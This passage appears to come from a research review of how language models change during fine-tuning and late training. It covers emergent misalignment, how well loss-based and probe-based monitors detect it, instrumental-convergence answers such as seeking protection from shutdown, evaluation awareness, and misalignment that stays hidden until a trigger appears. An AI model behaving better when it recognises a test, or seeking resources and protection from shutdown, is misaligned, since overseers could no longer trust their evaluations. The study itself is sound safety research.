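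Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who decomposed the change in behaviour during fine-tuning and found that alignment made up only about 3% of it and degraded last, after style had changed. A scan for the largest change in a model's output would therefore mostly find the change in style.

### What the loss shows

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models on several kinds of harmful data. In most cases, misalignment within a single run grew with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. They also tried several learning rate schedules on one model, but none produced a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment.

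If misalignment rises by the same amount each time the loss halves, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 nats raises it as much as a fall from 2 to 1. On a plot with a linear loss axis, the later fall looks almost flat even though the behaviour is still changing, so this relationship is consistent with a late onset.

The loss is much less useful to a developer who doesn't already know what the data will do. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights and tested them every 10 steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and examined how well measurements that take less compute could predict dangerous checkpoints on datasets not used to train the predictor.

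| What the predictor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Internal activity along seven directions for traits such as honesty and harmlessness | 1.8% | 2.0% |

It is partly unsurprising that the loss failed to predict changes in behaviour, because a loss of 1 nat on financial advice isn't comparable to a loss of 1 nat on number sequences. The size of the weight change was also a poor predictor, but the direction in which the model's internal activity had moved was a good one. The choice of directions mattered, since a predictor that used seven random directions instead of the trait directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. Even the trait directions gave little advance warning, though. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor first flagged a problem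 at the same checkpoint where the misaligned answers crossed the threshold.

In a control experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved internal activity about 70% as far along the seven directions as the dangerous training did. Yet the harmless runs ended with 0% to 0.46% misaligned answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous runs.

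### Problems solved and then lost

Fine-tuning also changes which problems a model can solve. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, by reinforcement learning and by ordinary fine-tuning, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They call it temporal forgetting when at least one checkpoint solves a problem that the final model fails. The table shows the share of all questions forgotten in each run.

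| Model and training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 19.0% | 15.8% | 40.9% |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 15.7% | 16.8% | 56.1% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 17.4% | 45.5% |
| 1.5B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.3% | 6.4% | 38.9% |
| Math-7B, fine-tuning | 19.0% | 14.2% | 49.0% |

The headline range of 6.4% to 56.1% comes from this table. The abstract describes it as a share of the final model's errors, but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions. As a share of errors, the range would be about 17% to 75%.

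The GPQA column shows very little forgetting in the ordinary sense. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of them correctly at least once but only 25% correctly at the end, and would appear to forget 65%. The fine-tuned 7B model scored 25.3% at the end, about what guessing would give. The two mathematics tests are better evidence of forgetting because a lucky guess is unlikely on them.

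A problem that a model solves half the time will look forgotten in some runs, so a fairer test gives the final model as many attempts as all the checkpoints combined. Li and Xu's team did this with 64 answers per question from the 7B model. Spreading the answers over all eight checkpoints, instead of taking them all from the last one, raised the share of problems solved at least once by 19 points on the 2024 AIME, 4 points on the 2025 AIME and 13 points on a third competition exam. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the AIME gains are about six problems and one problem. The checkpoints do seem to differ in which problems they can solve, beyond the chance variation in a single attempt.

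A fine-tuned model can fail questions that its base model solved, even when its total score is higher. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, a published fine-tuned model, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its base model, but it failed questions the base model had solved that made up 9.2% of the test.

### Released checkpoints from OLMo's later stages

Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from the stages after pretraining: instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with answers a program can check. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 tasks designed to reveal instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The last column compares each checkpoint with the instruction-tuned model, task by task.

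| Checkpoint | Tasks with such an answer | Tasks gained and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 25.0% | – |
| DPO | 38.2% | 18 gained, 8 lost |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 18 gained, 8 lost |
| Step 75 | 40.8% | 21 gained, 9 lost |
| Step 100 | 36.8% | 20 gained, 11 lost |
| Step 125 | 35.5% | 13 gained, 5 lost |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 15 gained, 8 lost |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | – |
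| Final model | 11.8% | 3 gained, 13 lost |

The peak at step 200 may be noise. With 76 tasks, the uncertainty range for the DPO score alone runs from 27.6% to 48.7%, which covers every checkpoint from DPO to step 200. The evidence for the drop to the final model is much stronger, at about four standard errors. So reinforcement learning probably reduced these answers overall, but a researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded the opposite.

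DPO produced a clearer shift in how often Olmo 3 7B complied with prompts that used role-play to get harmful content out of it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned checkpoint complied 39.3% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 70.0%. The paper searched specifically for types of prompt on which the model answered differently before and after DPO, so this example shows how large a shift can be, not how large it typically is.

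*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined odd habits that Ai2's Tülu 3 models had picked up in instruction tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Changes in representation geometry were more consistent. In their study of effective rank, Li and colleagues found that instruction tuning and DPO spread Tülu 3.1's representations over more directions, while reinforcement learning concentrated them and made the model's answers less varied.

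A model can also keep information that it stops using. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling one of ten obligations from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to read the same information from the model's internal activity, showed no downward trend. The paper acknowledges that a small decline would be easy to miss with only five checkpoints.

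### Evaluation awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a change that bears more directly on whether developers can trust their tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes an experimental run focused on capabilities, during which evaluation awareness, meaning how often the model's written reasoning treated its situation as a test, rose from 2% to 20.6%.

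A model that recognizes tests might behave better in them than elsewhere, so such a rise could make later tests less informative. The rise could also partly reflect the model writing down more of what it already noticed. The two figures come from the start and end of the run, so they don't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. OpenAI has not made the run's checkpoints public, so outside researchers can't measure what happened in between.

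### From small movements to hidden dispositions

These results feed an argument about a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to aim for and whether it behaves the same way under training as it does when it thinks nobody is checking. The conclusion is that a model's goals or honesty could change late in training without any sign in the loss. It rests on three premises:

1. Late training still changes the model by small but real amounts.
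2. A small change to a model can change its behaviour qualitatively.
3. The training loss would not show such a change.

The best-supported claim is that models keep changing. Kishino and colleagues measured differences between neighbouring late checkpoints far larger than sampling error, and Tigges and colleagues saw one attention head take over another's function. Neither group studied goals or honesty.

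The fine-tuning studies support the premise that small changes can alter behaviour. The rank-1 adapters of Turner's and Rao's teams are the clearest case, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which adding a single fixed vector to a model's internal activity caused broad misalignment. Temporal forgetting and the Olmo 3 results support the premise more loosely, since they involve much more training. But the adapters are small in the sense that they have few trained parameters, and a scaling factor of 256 amplifies their effect, whereas the premise about late training concerns small changes in predictions. Fine-tuned models typically end up about 36 times as far from their base model in KL divergence as two neighbouring late checkpoints are from each other.

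A simple calculation shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its loss barely changes. Suppose a model that always gave good answers to some kind of question now gives a bad one a fifth of the time, choosing between the two at the start of each answer. The probability of each good answer falls to 0.8 times its old value. On a good answer of 100 tokens, the loss rises by 0.22 nats in total, or 0.002 nats per token. In the units used for Pythia, that is about 0.0008 bits per byte, less than a tenth of the usual difference between neighbouring late checkpoints.

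A difference of 0.002 nats on one rare type of text would be too small to notice in the average loss, which supports the premise that a model can change while its training loss barely moves. Nghiem's finding that the training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints also supports it, although the loss in those runs was falling, not flat. Direct tests can miss a change too. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard test, but with an instruction that resembled the original coding data, it was misaligned on two of the eight test questions.

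The argument does not identify a cause. Training on bad advice pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, but there is no reason to expect late pretraining to push them towards dishonesty in particular. A random movement through Pythia-6.9B's weights would, on average, advance along any one chosen direction by only about 1/83,000 of its length, which is one over the square root of the number of weights. Much of the late change in predictions also reverses within a few thousand steps.

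Training moves the weights down the slope of the loss. The less a change of disposition affects the loss, the smaller the slope in that direction and the more weakly training pushes the model toward the change. If the change leaves the loss almost untouched, training on that loss won't drive it.

One way around this is a side effect, in which an update that improves something visible also changes a disposition. Emergent misalignment is an example, since the training data contained code and no opinions about humanity. Nghiem's results suggest that harmless data can have a similar effect. In two of the four models, LLaMA and Gemma, fine-tuning on school mathematics moved internal activity in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, and only the distance differed. So training may move a model in that direction more easily than the geometry of random movement implies.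 However, those models had already had safety training, which further training can erode. A model at the end of pretraining has no safety training to lose, and it will continue a dishonest text as readily as an honest one, so it is not obvious what it would mean for its honesty to change.

Reinforcement learning rewards answers instead of training a model to predict text. If recognizing a test or gaining resources helps the model earn reward, training can push it towards that behaviour for the whole run. The rise in evaluation awareness is the closest example, and the argument that drift is undirected has little force there. Training may have a direction even when the reward favours no particular answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with random rewards to OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, and still observed gains on test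 tasks. It then varied the training inputs and the source of the answers to find where the gains came from.

The argument is therefore much more plausible for reinforcement learning than for late pretraining. To test it directly for pretraining, researchers could apply the same short instruction tuning to ten consecutive late checkpoints, using several seeds for each, and ask the resulting models a few thousand questions about honesty and goals, with and without signs that they were being tested. If answers varied more between checkpoints than between seeds, and the difference persisted from one checkpoint to the next, drift would have changed something that the loss did not show.
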